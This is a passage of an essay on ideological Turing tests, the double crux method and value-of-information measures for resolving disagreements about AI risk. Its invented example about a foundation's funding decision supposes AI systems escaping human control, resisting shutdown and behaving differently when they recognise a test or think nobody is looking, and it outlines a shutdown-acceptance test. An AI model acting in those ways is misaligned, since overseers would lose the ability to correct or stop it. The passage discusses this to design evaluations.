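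It is unclear what those traces were. Pretenders may have given reasons that real party members rarely give, which would show misunderstanding. But they may only have written shorter sentences or used "I" less often, which would reflect the effort of writing something they did not believe. Any test judged by software has this problem, so organisers should check which features the software relies on before treating its success as evidence that the writers failed to understand.

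### Misrepresentation on ObamaCare and Vietnam

Two other experiments had less encouraging results. For *The straw man effect*, Yeomans (2022) paid Americans on both sides of the health-care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance, and used software to compare the imitations with genuine arguments. Participants could reproduce the other side's arguments only to a limited extent. Politically sophisticated participants were better than others at describing their own side's arguments, but no better at describing their opponents'. This fits Brand and colleagues' finding that time spent on a topic did not help.

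In the older experiment, from 1972, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that the typical hawk and the typical dove on campus would endorse. A second group of hawks then judged the hawk statements, and a second group of doves judged the dove statements. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements written by doves as too extreme, but also 11 of 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 written by hawks and 8 of 40 written by other doves. Caplan described the experiment on Econlib (2013), quoting a summary by the psychologist Clark McCauley.

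McCauley concluded that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, while hawks only slightly exaggerated how extreme the typical dove was. The counts alone are weak evidence for the first claim, since a difference between 16 and 11 out of 40 could easily arise by chance. The number of genuine statements that failed is more striking. Hawks also overestimated how extreme a typical hawk was, so an organiser who counted only the doves' 16 failures would have blamed doves for a mistake that hawks made nearly as often.

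Dawes and colleagues offered two explanations for why people exaggerate their opponents' views. People may disregard signs that an opponent is moderate because moderate positions are harder to take in, or they may exaggerate because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. Caplan thought a well-designed ideological Turing test would remove the second motive, because people who describe a view accurately have more credibility when they reject it.

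A reader of Econlib proposed a third explanation, that outsiders may be accurately describing a somewhat different group. The reader, who was not a libertarian, pictured libertarians who agreed with Caplan's blog, and thought a description of them would strike a milder libertarian as extreme. Doves may likewise have been picturing the hawks who argued with them on campus.

Yeomans found the opposite error, with imitations generally less extreme than genuine arguments. The payment may have contributed, since people who want to be convincing have a reason to tone down a caricature. Or people may find it hard to argue with full conviction for a view they reject. In either case, judges who treat extremeness as a sign of imitation will sometimes mistake the genuine text for the imitation.

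### Imitation and hostility

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, focused more on how imitating opponents affects the imitator than on how well people do it. They assigned 203 students at the University of Michigan to argue for their own or the opposite side of an issue such as abortion, mask rules or aid to Ukraine. Of these, 153 debated in an anonymous text chat and 50 wrote an essay. The researchers paired debaters who privately agreed, so one of them was always pretending. Other students from the same session judged who was pretending and who argued better.

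The students rated their feelings towards people on each side of the issue before the exercise, right after it and about two weeks later. Right after the exercise, 60% of those who had written for the opposite side felt warmer than before towards the side they liked less, as did 44% of those who had debated for the opposite side. At the follow-up, the figures were 38% and 52%. The researchers concluded that debating reduced hostility for longer than writing did.

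That conclusion needs more evidence. Only 13 of the students who had written for the opposite side answered the follow-up survey, and the difference between them and the debaters could have been due to chance. The researchers also could not show that debaters who argued the opposite side became less hostile than debaters who argued their own. The essays came from a later semester, around the 2024 presidential election.

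The effect on opinions was clearer. Right after the exercise, 68% of those who had written for the opposite side had moved towards it, compared with 21% of those who had written for their own. For debaters, the figures were 48% and 27%. Students the judges found authentic did not change their opinions reliably more than the others.

The experiment does not show how well the students imitated each other. Judges rated about half of all participants as authentic, but they were in effect choosing one pretender from each pair, so the share would have been about half whether the judges were guessing or always right.

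### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from how the results were summarized. In both Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols's experiment and Yeomans's, people were poor at spotting imitations, but software found differences between imitations and genuine texts. Mastroianni and colleagues relied mainly on the readers and reported that both parties can pass, whereas Yeomans treated the software's comparison as the measure of understanding and reported that partisans misrepresent each other. Brand and colleagues' results could also be summarized more pessimistically, since holders of every view preferred the genuine arguments.

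The tasks also differed in what a writer had to know. To pass as a Democrat, a writer only needs to sound like one of the many kinds of Democrat, and some genuine statements are so odd that almost anything looks plausible beside them. Yeomans asked for the most common arguments on a side, which requires knowing how common each argument is. Dawes and colleagues asked for the typical hawk or dove, which even members of the group got wrong. A person could do well at the first task and badly at the others while understanding both sides equally well.

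Brand and colleagues found fairly good understanding and Yeomans did not, but both asked for lists of arguments rather than complete statements, so that format cannot by itself explain why their results differ. The topics may matter more. Mastroianni and colleagues suggest that their writers did well because everyone in America constantly hears what Democrats and Republicans think. Brand and colleagues found the lowest relative pass rates on Covid-19 vaccines, a newer dispute than the study's other two topics.

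The American test was probably easier for impostors because a hundred words leave little room for a mistake. Mastroianni and colleagues thought impostors might fail if they had to write a thousand words, but noted that genuine partisans might also struggle to stay convincing for that long, so a longer test would not necessarily make the two easier to tell apart.

Judging also matters. Brand and colleagues' raters were not looking for impostors and read edited arguments with the sarcasm removed. Mastroianni and colleagues' readers knew that some statements were fake but usually gave writers the benefit of the doubt. The experiments can't show how much each of these differences contributed, because none compared how well imitations did when the task or the judging changed but the topic stayed the same.

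### Applying the results to AI risk

The encouraging pass rates on Brexit and party politics may not carry over to AI risk. Most people have heard the main arguments about Brexit many times. Fewer have heard a careful case that advanced AI would be hard to control, or a careful reply to it, and each depends on several connected steps. But people who have argued about AI risk for years may know each other's positions as well as members of rival political parties do. They would have to be tested directly, because studies of vegans or Democrats can't show whether this is true.

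Live questions or predictions would test participants better than a hundred-word statement. Judges who know a technical subject can check the reasoning, which is an advantage over party politics. Suppose an impostor writes that AI could not resist being switched off because it has no survival instinct. A general reader may accept this as a typical sceptical argument, but a well-read sceptic would know that the case for concern does not depend on a survival instinct, and would expect a real sceptic to explain why an AI system's other goals would not give it a reason to resist shutdown.

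An organiser should also ask judges to mark the sentence that made them suspicious, so that both sides can see where the imitation failed. If most judges mark a turn of phrase, the imitator has a problem with style, whereas if they mark a step in the argument, the imitator has probably misunderstood it.

People in the AI debate often say they understand the other side because they have read it for years. The experiments give little support for this inference. In Brand and colleagues' study, reading and discussion did not predict success, and in Yeomans's study, sophistication did not help people describe their opponents. Writers in the American study could not predict their own results. Complaints that the other side does not understand are no more reliable, since readers in the American study could not recognise real members of their own party.

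The choice of pass criterion could easily produce a false winner. Some sceptics may be like the non-vegans: they think an AI catastrophe is unlikely because nobody has convinced them otherwise, and they aren't very enthusiastic about any particular argument against it. Concerned people may agree strongly with most arguments for concern. An absolute criterion would then make sceptics look like the better imitators, even if both sides understood each other equally well. Comparing the average ratings of imitations and genuine texts, without rounding, avoids this problem.

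Finding enough judges will be difficult. If each judge reads eight texts, it takes about 37 well-read sceptics to show that such judges cannot tell imitations from genuine texts, to within 10 percentage points of chance. The 2023 study of concerned people and sceptics had 22 participants across both sides. Widening the margin to 20 points reduces the requirement to about 54 independent judgments, or nine or ten judges, but judges who were right two times in three would then count as unable to tell. Agreement ratings make better use of a small panel, because a rating from 1 to 7 carries more information than a guess of "real" or "fake". They would also suit summaries of the other side's arguments, such as those collected in the 2023 study, in which the writers do not pretend to be someone else.

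Finally, the organiser should record everyone's forecasts before and after the writing. Gamba and colleagues found that people who argue for the opposite side often move towards it. If a concerned person's estimate falls from 20% to 15% after an afternoon of writing as a sceptic, they may have learned something or talked themselves into the lower estimate. Another forecast a few weeks later would show whether the change lasted.

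## Running a double crux step by step

A writer who can pass as a sceptic knows what sceptics believe but may not know which of those beliefs keeps their forecasts of AI risk low. Sceptics may not know either. Double crux is a way for both sides to find out.

Sabien sets out five steps in the CFAR handbook: find a disagreement, make it concrete, look for double cruxes, check that they are real, and repeat.

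### Before starting

In the 2017 essay, Sabien asks both people to bring humility, good faith, curiosity and confidence that the question has a true answer. Sabien advises against the exercise when time is short, the issue is minor or the two are already on bad terms.

Dan (no surname given), who worked at CFAR, expects double crux to help most when people will act on the answer and badly want to get it right. Dan also expects it to help when the other person knows things that nobody can look up, and when neither person has yet worked out in detail why they believe what they do. One of Dan's examples is two founders who disagree about whether to focus on improving their company's product.

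Arguments about AI risk fit this description only partly. Nobody can look up whether AI will escape human control, but people who have argued about it for years usually have a detailed case ready and often have no decision to make together. Two foundation employees who must decide whether to fund research on controlling AI are better placed to use double crux than two podcast guests.

Both people also need to know something about the subject. A reader of the handbook compared a discussion among rationalists to debating whether a surgeon was cutting correctly without knowing any medicine. The participants kept searching their own beliefs for a crux when they should have read a textbook. Two people who don't know how companies train AI systems would do better to read about that first.

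### The steps

The first step is to state the disagreement in terms that both people understand the same way. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA official in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. Kent found that they had meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%. Two people could likewise agree that "AI will probably escape human control" while meaning different things by "probably" and "escape". Sabien recommends defining the terms, attaching numbers and choosing a specific case, so that "should you be more outgoing?" becomes "should you have said hello to Steve yesterday?"

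Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux for CFAR more than anyone else, estimates in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that about half of all disagreements disappear at this stage. Tyre attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific.

Each person then lists their own cruxes, for instance by completing "I would stop believing this if...". People can identify their own cruxes more easily than an opponent's. In an ordinary argument they also have a motive to hide them. Sabien describes how someone who wants to win may hide their true crux among eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the other ten.

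The two compare lists and look for overlap. In Tyre's experience, though, shared cruxes seldom come from comparing lists. More often one person makes a point and the other checks whether it would change their own mind. Tyre does not endorse Sabien's five steps as an order to follow, and in *The Basic Double Crux pattern* replaces them with four questions for a facilitator to ask:

1. Have I understood your point?
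2. If it turned out to be false, would you change your mind about the main question?
3. (To the other person) Do you think it is true?
4. (To the other person) If you came to agree with it, would you change your mind too?

Tyre's example is deliberately silly. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea because it causes cancer, but she would not object to tea if it didn't. Alex loves tea and thinks the cancer claim is crazy, but would give up tea if it were true. The answers are yes, yes, no and yes, so the cancer claim is a double crux.

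Before accepting a candidate crux, both people should spend some time imagining that it is true and then that it is false, and notice any reluctance to draw the conclusion that follows. Once they agree on what would follow either way, they can treat the crux as a new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it, repeating this until they reach something they can look up or test. Tyre advises writing down the whole chain. If they settle the question at the bottom, they have to work back up and check at each level that their minds really have changed.

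### An invented example

In this invented example, Nadia and Karl work for a foundation that is deciding whether to fund research on controlling advanced AI. Nadia thinks AI will probably escape human control, and Karl thinks it probably won't. Their colleague Ruth facilitates their conversation.

Ruth asks what escape would look like. "A system copies itself somewhere and we can't get it back," says Nadia. "If that only lasts an afternoon, it's an outage," says Karl. They agree to define escape as a system that, at some time before 2050, keeps running for a month while its developer and at least one government are trying to shut it down. Nadia puts the chance at 70% and Karl at 10%.

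Nadia's first reason is that AI will become much more intelligent than people. "And if it never did?" asks Ruth. "Then I'd be down to a few per cent." Ruth asks Karl whether he expects AI to overtake people. "Sure. I'd give it ten years." Ruth crosses the claim out. It is a crux for Nadia, but Karl agrees with it, so it can't be why they disagree.

Karl goes next. "A company that loses control of its product loses a fortune. They'll be careful." Without that incentive, he says, he would think escape more likely than not. Nadia doubts that companies will be careful, so this could be a double crux. But when Ruth asks whether she would change her mind if Karl were right, she says no. "They can be as careful as they like. They don't know how to do it." Ruth crosses this one out too, because it is a crux only for Karl.

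"What don't they know how to do?" asks Ruth.

Nadia says, "Train a system to let you switch it off, and have it still do so in a situation it never saw in training, when it thinks nobody is looking."

"I think it would hold up," says Karl. "Most of what these systems learn carries over."

Ruth asks each of them to suppose they are wrong. Nadia says that if the training did carry over, she would drop to 20%. Karl takes longer, then says, "If they'd made a serious effort and it still didn't work, I suppose I'd be at 60%."

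They now have a double crux, but "carry over" is still vague. After some haggling, they agree on a test. An outside team will write 200 situations, unseen by the developer, where the system can finish its task only by preventing its own shutdown. To pass, the system must accept shutdown in at least 199. The team will run the test on the most capable system available to it in each of the next two years. Karl gives a 90% chance that both systems will pass, and Nadia gives 20%.

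Two years is a long time to wait for a funding decision, so Ruth looks for an underlying disagreement they can test sooner and asks Nadia why she expects failure. Nadia thinks training teaches a system to please whoever is grading it, while Karl thinks it teaches the system to accept shutdown in general. They could check a small version of this within weeks by training an existing model to accept shutdown during programming tasks, then testing whether it also accepts shutdown while answering email. Both say the result would change what they expect from the larger test.

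Real conversations are slower, and Tyre says any of the four questions can take fifteen minutes. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours, most of which goes to calming people down and translating what one person means into terms the other can use.

### How the search fails

Karl might have answered every question with "I'd move a little, but not much." A view like that rests on many weak reasons and has no obvious crux. Ruth could ask whether the reasons have a common source. For example, Karl may discount a dozen different warnings because he expects progress to come in small steps that leave time to correct mistakes. If they don't, she can list all the considerations on paper and discuss them one at a time, as Tyre sometimes does. This needs a firm facilitator, because people keep jumping between them.

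Sometimes a crux combines two claims. Nadia might say that neither good training methods nor careful companies alone would reassure her, but that both together would. Tyre thinks such cruxes are common, though one person who attended a CFAR workshop remembered that it didn't cover them at all. Nadia and Karl could still use the combined claim, but their 200 situations would test only half of it.

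A crux can also be as hard to settle as the original question. If Nadia and Karl had stopped at "AI systems will share our goals", neither could have said what they would expect to observe. Someone who tried Tyre's method on whether advertising does more harm than good ended up asking how bad the harmful parts are, which more or less restates the dispute. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about predicting an American recession. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is too vague to resolve, but people can check whether investment in AI data centres falls in the next six months. When nobody can check the crux directly, Ray, who wrote a short summary of the method for LessWrong, suggests looking for a related fact that would be evidence about it.

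It is harder to notice that a stated crux is not the real reason, because the sign may come only after the result arrives, when the person accepts it but their forecast hardly moves. A reader of Tyre's post explained one way this can happen. Nadia may have doubted the training because she already thought AI was dangerous, and not the other way round. If the systems then passed the test, her original reason for worrying would remain, and she would be more puzzled than persuaded. Ruth could guard against this by asking when Nadia first began to worry and what she had just read or seen.

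An audience makes this failure more likely because, as Tyre points out, admitting "that would change my mind" can sound to outsiders like endorsing the claim. Some people won't consider the hypothetical at all. When asked to suppose that vaccines cause autism, they reply that vaccines don't. One reader thought reasonable people do this too, and suggested replacing "tea" with advanced AI and "cancer" with existential risk to see it happen.

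Nadia and Karl could also disagree about what their test result means. If the system accepts shutdown all 200 times, Nadia may say that it recognised the test. Karl may answer that no result would ever satisfy her. They would then be arguing about what counts as evidence, or about who has the burden of proof. They can prevent some of this by agreeing beforehand on what would show that the system knew it was in a test. But Nadia may think that experiments on today's systems reveal almost nothing about far more capable ones, while Karl thinks they are the best guide available. A reader of Sabien's essay asked what people should do when every crux leads back to a difference like this, and doubted that any reliable method exists.

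The last failure is that the conversation descends into values, which shows when two people agree on the forecast but still disagree about what to do. If Nadia and Karl both settled on 10%, Karl might still prefer to spend the money on malaria. A commenter on Ray's summary warned that people in this position may agree on a crux that sounds relevant but has no connection to their motives. For example, parents who disagree about spanking might agree to settle the question by looking at its correlation with lifetime earnings. Tyre thinks disagreements rarely come down to fundamental values, and would first try other questions.

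### Lewis's critique and the replies

Gregory Lewis's main objection to double crux, in a 2017 critique on LessWrong, was that double cruxes are rare on questions where reasonable people differ, because their views rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. For example, Lewis was fairly sceptical about God but expected to remain so even if the argument from evil failed. Similarly, a believer who came to accept that argument might still believe for other reasons.

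Evidence that would change one person's mind may also have little effect on the other person. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but Lewis saw no reason to expect the same of Shulman, who might have other reasons for thinking well of the institute.

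Lewis also proposed testing whether people's stated cruxes are real by checking that they are no more confident of a belief than of its crux. Suppose someone is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad and names "it would cause a recession" as a crux, but is only 60% sure of that. If raising taxes is bad only when it causes a recession, they should be at most 60% sure that it is bad. Lewis offered to bet, at five to one, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would fail this test.

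The rule is a little too strict, because a person can change their mind without becoming certain of the opposite. Someone who is 70% sure of the belief and 60% sure of the crux breaks the rule, but could consistently lower their confidence in the belief to 25% if the crux turned out to be false. In the tax example, however, the person's numbers mean they would still be at least 75% sure that raising taxes is bad even without a recession, so the recession is one consideration among several, as Lewis suspected. Nadia satisfies the rule, since she is 70% sure of escape and 80% sure that at least one system will fail the test.

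Lewis went further and argued that having a crux is often a bad sign, because an important belief should not depend on one shaky claim. If two people both give too much weight to the same consideration, settling it may bring them into agreement and take both further from the truth. The best philosophers Lewis knew follow a practice that Lewis preferred to double crux. They each give their strongest considerations, rank them by how much their confidence depends on each and how easily it might shift, and discuss them in that order, moving on when a topic stops being productive. They don't have to find one consideration that would decide the matter for both sides. Lewis suspected that any benefit of double crux comes from curiosity and a willingness to change one's mind, which people can have without the technique.

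Tyre replied under the critique, conceding that double crux is hard to use successfully and that most of the complete successes Tyre could recall were between CFAR staff, who knew the method extremely well. Tyre was not convinced that it was the best way to resolve disagreements, and more often used a one-sided approach that required nothing special of the other person.

But Tyre did not accept that cruxes are rare. People have many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If they learned that they were on the moon, all of those reasons would become irrelevant. Two people with long lists of considerations may likewise differ over a single assumption that neither has mentioned. In one real conversation about open borders, the two people found that they disagreed about how many more immigrants would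 come, and they resolved this with published statistics and a rough calculation.

In the later post, Tyre added an argument from probability. If two people's views each depended on 50 independent factors, it would be very unlikely for most of those factors to point in opposite directions for the two people. So when people disagree strongly, a few underlying beliefs are probably shaping the rest. This seems right for two people who meet by chance, but it is weaker when an organiser has picked people because their forecasts are far apart, since that selects for people whose independent factors happen to point mostly the same way.

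Sabien replied that people often list many reasons when one of them far outweighs the others. Sabien agreed that the frequency of double cruxes matters. Finding them in 40% to 70% of disagreements would make the technique highly valuable, while at 10% to 25% Sabien would lean towards giving up on it. Sabien also allowed that careful reasoners, who deliberately base each belief on many considerations, would probably get less from the exercise. Double crux may therefore work least well for the people who have thought about AI risk the longest.

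Lewis noticed that CFAR's own staff disagreed about how many cruxes a belief usually has. Sabien said there is surprisingly often a single crux, while Dan said a typical belief has many. If Sabien is right, people can stop searching once they find one, but if Dan is right, they should keep going.

### The evidence that it works

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of double crux. CFAR's evidence for it is mostly its instructors' impressions and reports from several hundred people who learned the method at its workshops. Lewis compared this evidence to a chiropractor's certainty that the treatment works. The instructors had designed the technique, and many of the participants had paid a lot to learn it.

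Dan posted survey results under Lewis's critique. At the end of a workshop class, 124 participants filled in a short form about a roughly 20-minute conversation, during which staff were available to help. They rated the conversation's value at 7.8 out of 10 on average, and 49% said they had found a double crux. The average rating was 8.1 among those who had found one and 7.6 among the rest.

The 49% falls within the range that Sabien said would make the technique highly valuable. But the participants chose their own topics, judged their own success, and did not report whether anyone had changed their mind. People who enjoyed a conversation may also have been more likely to say it had reached a crux. Tyre later wrote that most participants probably don't learn the knack of finding double cruxes from the workshop class, which lasts about an hour, and that teaching it takes about three hours.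 If so, some of the 49% had probably found something less than a double crux, or had found one only because an instructor helped.

Sabien also described an informal comparison at one workshop, where Tyre and Lauren Lee taught half the participants double crux while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements. But only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and Sabien recognised that this could explain the difference. The result therefore fits Lewis's suspicion that the useful part of double crux is something other than the crux.

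An organiser could run a better trial by pairing people who disagree, assigning half the pairs at random to double crux and the other half to Lewis's ranked considerations, and telling both groups to make their claims specific. Everyone would record their forecasts before the exercise, right after it and a month later. Each person could also summarise their partner's reasons, and the partner would grade the summary.

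### Human and AI facilitators

Tyre strongly recommends a facilitator for almost any difficult conversation. The participants are busy examining their own beliefs, and a third person can keep track of the current question and bring them back when they drift. In one of Tyre's conversations, about the Black Lives Matter protests, the other person kept drifting away from a question about whether the leaders' strategy would work. When Tyre eventually pointed this out, it turned out that the person saw the protests as an expression of pain as well as a strategy, and feared that criticising the strategy would amount to telling people to keep quiet. For a group of three, Sabien suggests that whoever is talking least should work out how the other two are misunderstanding each other and explain it to them.

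Skilled facilitators are scarce, so some developers have tried to replace them with language models. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* introduced one in January 2024, built on OpenAI's GPT and available in the chat programs Slack and Discord. After two people named themselves in a command, the bot questioned them about their reasons. In the developers' example, two colleagues disagree about whether their organisation needs a code of conduct, and the bot helps them see that they differ over whether a code is useful without enforcement. The developers warned that the bot was less useful for conflicts of interest, personal values, and deeply technical or highly abstract topics. Many arguments about AI risk involve all of these. The developers shut down the hosted versions in May 2025 but left the source code open for others to use.

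Other tools look for cruxes in what people have already said. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a trial of a crux-finding feature in Talk to the City, a program that summarises large collections of opinions. The trial used statements by well-known people in AI. In one run, the feature surprised the tester by finding no disagreement between Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency developer who is more cautious about AI. It also listed the researcher Katja Grace as disagreeing with a proposed crux, based on a claim that working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment. The tester had to search the program's logs to find the source of that claim. A participant in a live conversation could have corrected such an attribution immediately.

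The most successful case so far is a psychology study run as an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, used language models to help study why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate more when the minority in the display is also a minority where the viewers live.

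The models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show where the camps disagreed, and drafted experiments. The researchers improved the drafts and ran two experiments, which showed that people do overestimate more in that case. When the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

The models did much of what Ruth did for Nadia and Karl, and they may have seemed more impartial than a human colleague. But Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one that used no AI, so it does not show how much the models helped. New data also helped. A model could draft an experiment on AI risk just as easily, but nobody can yet run a decisive experiment on many of the questions that divide concerned people from sceptics.

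*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares language models with novice human mediators in disputes over matters such as negative reviews and apologies. The mediators aim to calm the two sides and help them find trade-offs. Those skills would help with the defensiveness that Tyre spends hours on, but they don't include finding a crux.

Models may not be good at that part. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked a model to forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and to say in advance which factual questions its forecasts would disagree about. They then compared pairs of finished forecasts to find the actual disagreements, and grouped questions that meant much the same thing. Only 13% of the groups contained both a predicted question and a real one. Randomly shuffling the labels "predicted" and "real" would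 have given 39%. For one game, the model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts differed over how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball. On 15 questions about world events, the figure was 40%, against 71% with shuffled labels.

The main models were small, and Reber and colleagues did not measure how much each missed question would have changed a forecast, so some of the misses may not have mattered. No one has run the same experiment on people. Still, the result is a reason not to ask a model for the cruxes of a dispute about AI before it has worked through the arguments. A facilitator could instead have the model write several independent cases for and against and compare them, as the researchers did to find the real disagreements. People could try something similar by writing down the reasoning behind their forecast on several days before listing their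 cruxes.

Dai and colleagues had eight larger models propose questions that should bear on 293 prediction markets, where people bet on events, and measured how far the odds moved when the answers came in. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. The markets reflect the views of many traders, so a question that hardly moves the odds could still divide two particular people. For now, it is safer to have a model suggest candidate cruxes and let the two people answer Tyre's four questions about each.

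## Calculating how far a crux would move each side

Karl told Ruth that if he was wrong about training, his forecast of escape would rise from 10% to 60%. Most people say only "that would change my mind", without saying how far they would move or how likely they think they are to move. Both can be calculated from a few probabilities.

Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. P(U) is the chance someone gives to the catastrophe now. P(U|C) is a conditional forecast, the chance they would give if they learned that C was true, and P(U|not C) is the chance they would give if they learned that C was false. Their present forecast should be the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is:

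P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Two people can therefore reach different forecasts because they disagree about how likely C is, what would follow from it, or both.

### An ideal double crux

Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic agree that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if C is true and 2% if it is false. The concerned person thinks C is 90% likely, and the sceptic thinks it is 10% likely.

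Concerned person: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2%

Sceptic: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

The two sides are 22.4 percentage points apart. Settling C would close that gap, because both would go to 30% if C is true and to 2% if it is false.

Neither person expects to move far. The concerned person sees a 90% chance of rising by 2.8 points and a 10% chance of falling by 25.2, which averages 5 points of movement. The sceptic's average is also 5 points. But each expects the other to move by about 23 points, because each is confident about how C will turn out. An organiser who asked people only how much they expected a question to change their own minds would undervalue this one.

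Nadia and Karl's test is less perfect but still good. She thought a failure 80% likely, and he thought it 10% likely. For their answers to Ruth to be consistent, a failure must move Nadia from 70% to 82.5% and Karl from 10% to 60%. Two passes must instead move her to 20% and him to about 4.4%. They start 60 points apart and end 22.5 points apart after a failure, or about 16 after two passes.

### Why a question can matter to both sides without bringing them together

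*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the Forecasting Research Institute's full report on its 2023 study, describes two hypothetical people to show how informative the best questions were. The concerned person starts with a forecast of 25%, thinks an event is 20% likely, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The sceptic starts at 1%, also thinks an event is 20% likely, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't.

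The report treats them separately, but suppose the event is the same for both. The average movement each should expect is

Concerned person: 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points

Sceptic: 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59 ≈ 0.95 points

For each person, the possible rise and the possible fall always contribute equally to the average, because someone who expected their forecast to rise on balance should already have raised it.

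The question matters to both people, including the sceptic, whose 0.95 points is nearly as large as their whole forecast. On average, though, the answer would not bring the two any closer. They are 24 points apart now. If the event happens, they will be 2.8 points apart, and if it doesn't, 29.3. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is 24 points again.

The same thing happens whenever two people give C the same probability. Call that probability p. Let d₁ be the difference between their forecasts if C is true, and d₀ the difference if it is false. By the formula for P(U), the difference between their present forecasts is p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀. The size of a sum is never greater than the sizes of its parts added together, so

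|p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀| ≤ p × |d₁| + (1 − p) × |d₀|

The left side is the current gap, and the right side is the expected gap after both people learn whether C is true. The expected gap, in percentage points, therefore cannot be smaller than the current one. The two are equal if the same person would have the higher forecast whether C is true or false, as in the example. If who has the higher forecast would depend on C, the expected gap is larger. Suppose both people are at 10% and think C is as likely as not, but one would go to 20% if C were true and 0% if it were false, while the other would do the reverse. They agree now but would be 20 points apart after learning the answer, whichever it is.

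The proof only concerns averages, and in the example there is still a 20% chance that the gap almost disappears. But an organiser can use it to screen questions easily, by asking both sides for P(C) before anything harder. If they agree on P(C), C may still be worth studying, but they shouldn't expect the answer to settle their dispute.

The two people may also need to disagree about C by a lot. If they share the same conditional forecasts, the gap between their overall forecasts is the difference in their P(C) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional forecasts. In the ideal example this is 0.8 × 28 = 22.4 points. Conditional forecasts can't differ by more than 100 points, so a question can fully close a 20-point gap in this way only if their probabilities for C differ by at least 20 points. Disagreements that large are hard to find on questions about the near future. Rosenberg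 and colleagues note that in an earlier forecasting tournament, experts and skilled generalist forecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute goes further and argues that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question whose answer would, in expectation, greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This need not be true, since two people can stay 80 points apart on C, as in the ideal example. It is more plausible as a guess about people who have already discussed the obvious candidate questions.

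### Value of information

Expected movement in percentage points is easy to understand, but it counts a move from 0.1% to 1.1% the same as a move from 50% to 51%, even though the first multiplies the forecast by eleven and the second barely changes it in proportion. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a measure based on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much a person expects the answer to improve their log score on U.

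Its building block is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two forecasts a and b of the same event:

KL(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

As *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) explains, this is how much better someone who believes a expects to score than someone who forecasts b. It is zero when the forecasts are equal. The institute's formula averages it over the two possible answers:

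VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

All the probabilities, including P(C), are the person's own. The institute's published figures use base-10 logarithms. Another base would rescale every VOI but not change their ratios.

A VOI means little by itself, so the institute also reports it as a percentage of the maximum. The best possible question for someone is U itself, which would take them to 0% or 100%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a related study of how to generate informative questions, point out that the VOI of this perfect question equals the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

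Maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U)

For the two hypothetical people, the measures give quite different impressions:

| Measure | Concerned person (25%) | Sceptic (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected movement | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.244 | 0.024 |
| Percentage of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned person expects to move eight times as many points as the sceptic. But the question would give the sceptic nearly twice as large a share of what they could possibly learn about U, because the sceptic is already fairly sure of the answer and has less left to learn.

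Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the formula alone still gives the second change a divergence almost nine times as large, compared with thirty times as large in percentage points. The order reverses only after dividing by the maximum. Percentages of the maximum therefore suit someone who shares their intuition, while someone who cares about the expected number of lives at stake may prefer plain percentage points.

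VOI uses the person's own P(C), so it misses the same thing that expected movement misses in the ideal example. The institute also calculated a version that combines one group's updates with the other group's P(C), which measures how much each group expects the other to learn. For a question about whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities in AI systems, the sceptics' median VOI rose more than a hundredfold when the researchers used the concerned group's P(C). Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a large difference like this is an opportunity for one side to bet that the other will be more surprised than it expects.

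### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should shrink once they learn the answer. The institute measures disagreement by adding the divergence in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This is what the first person would gain by adopting the second person's forecast if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's if the first is right. VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement afterwards:

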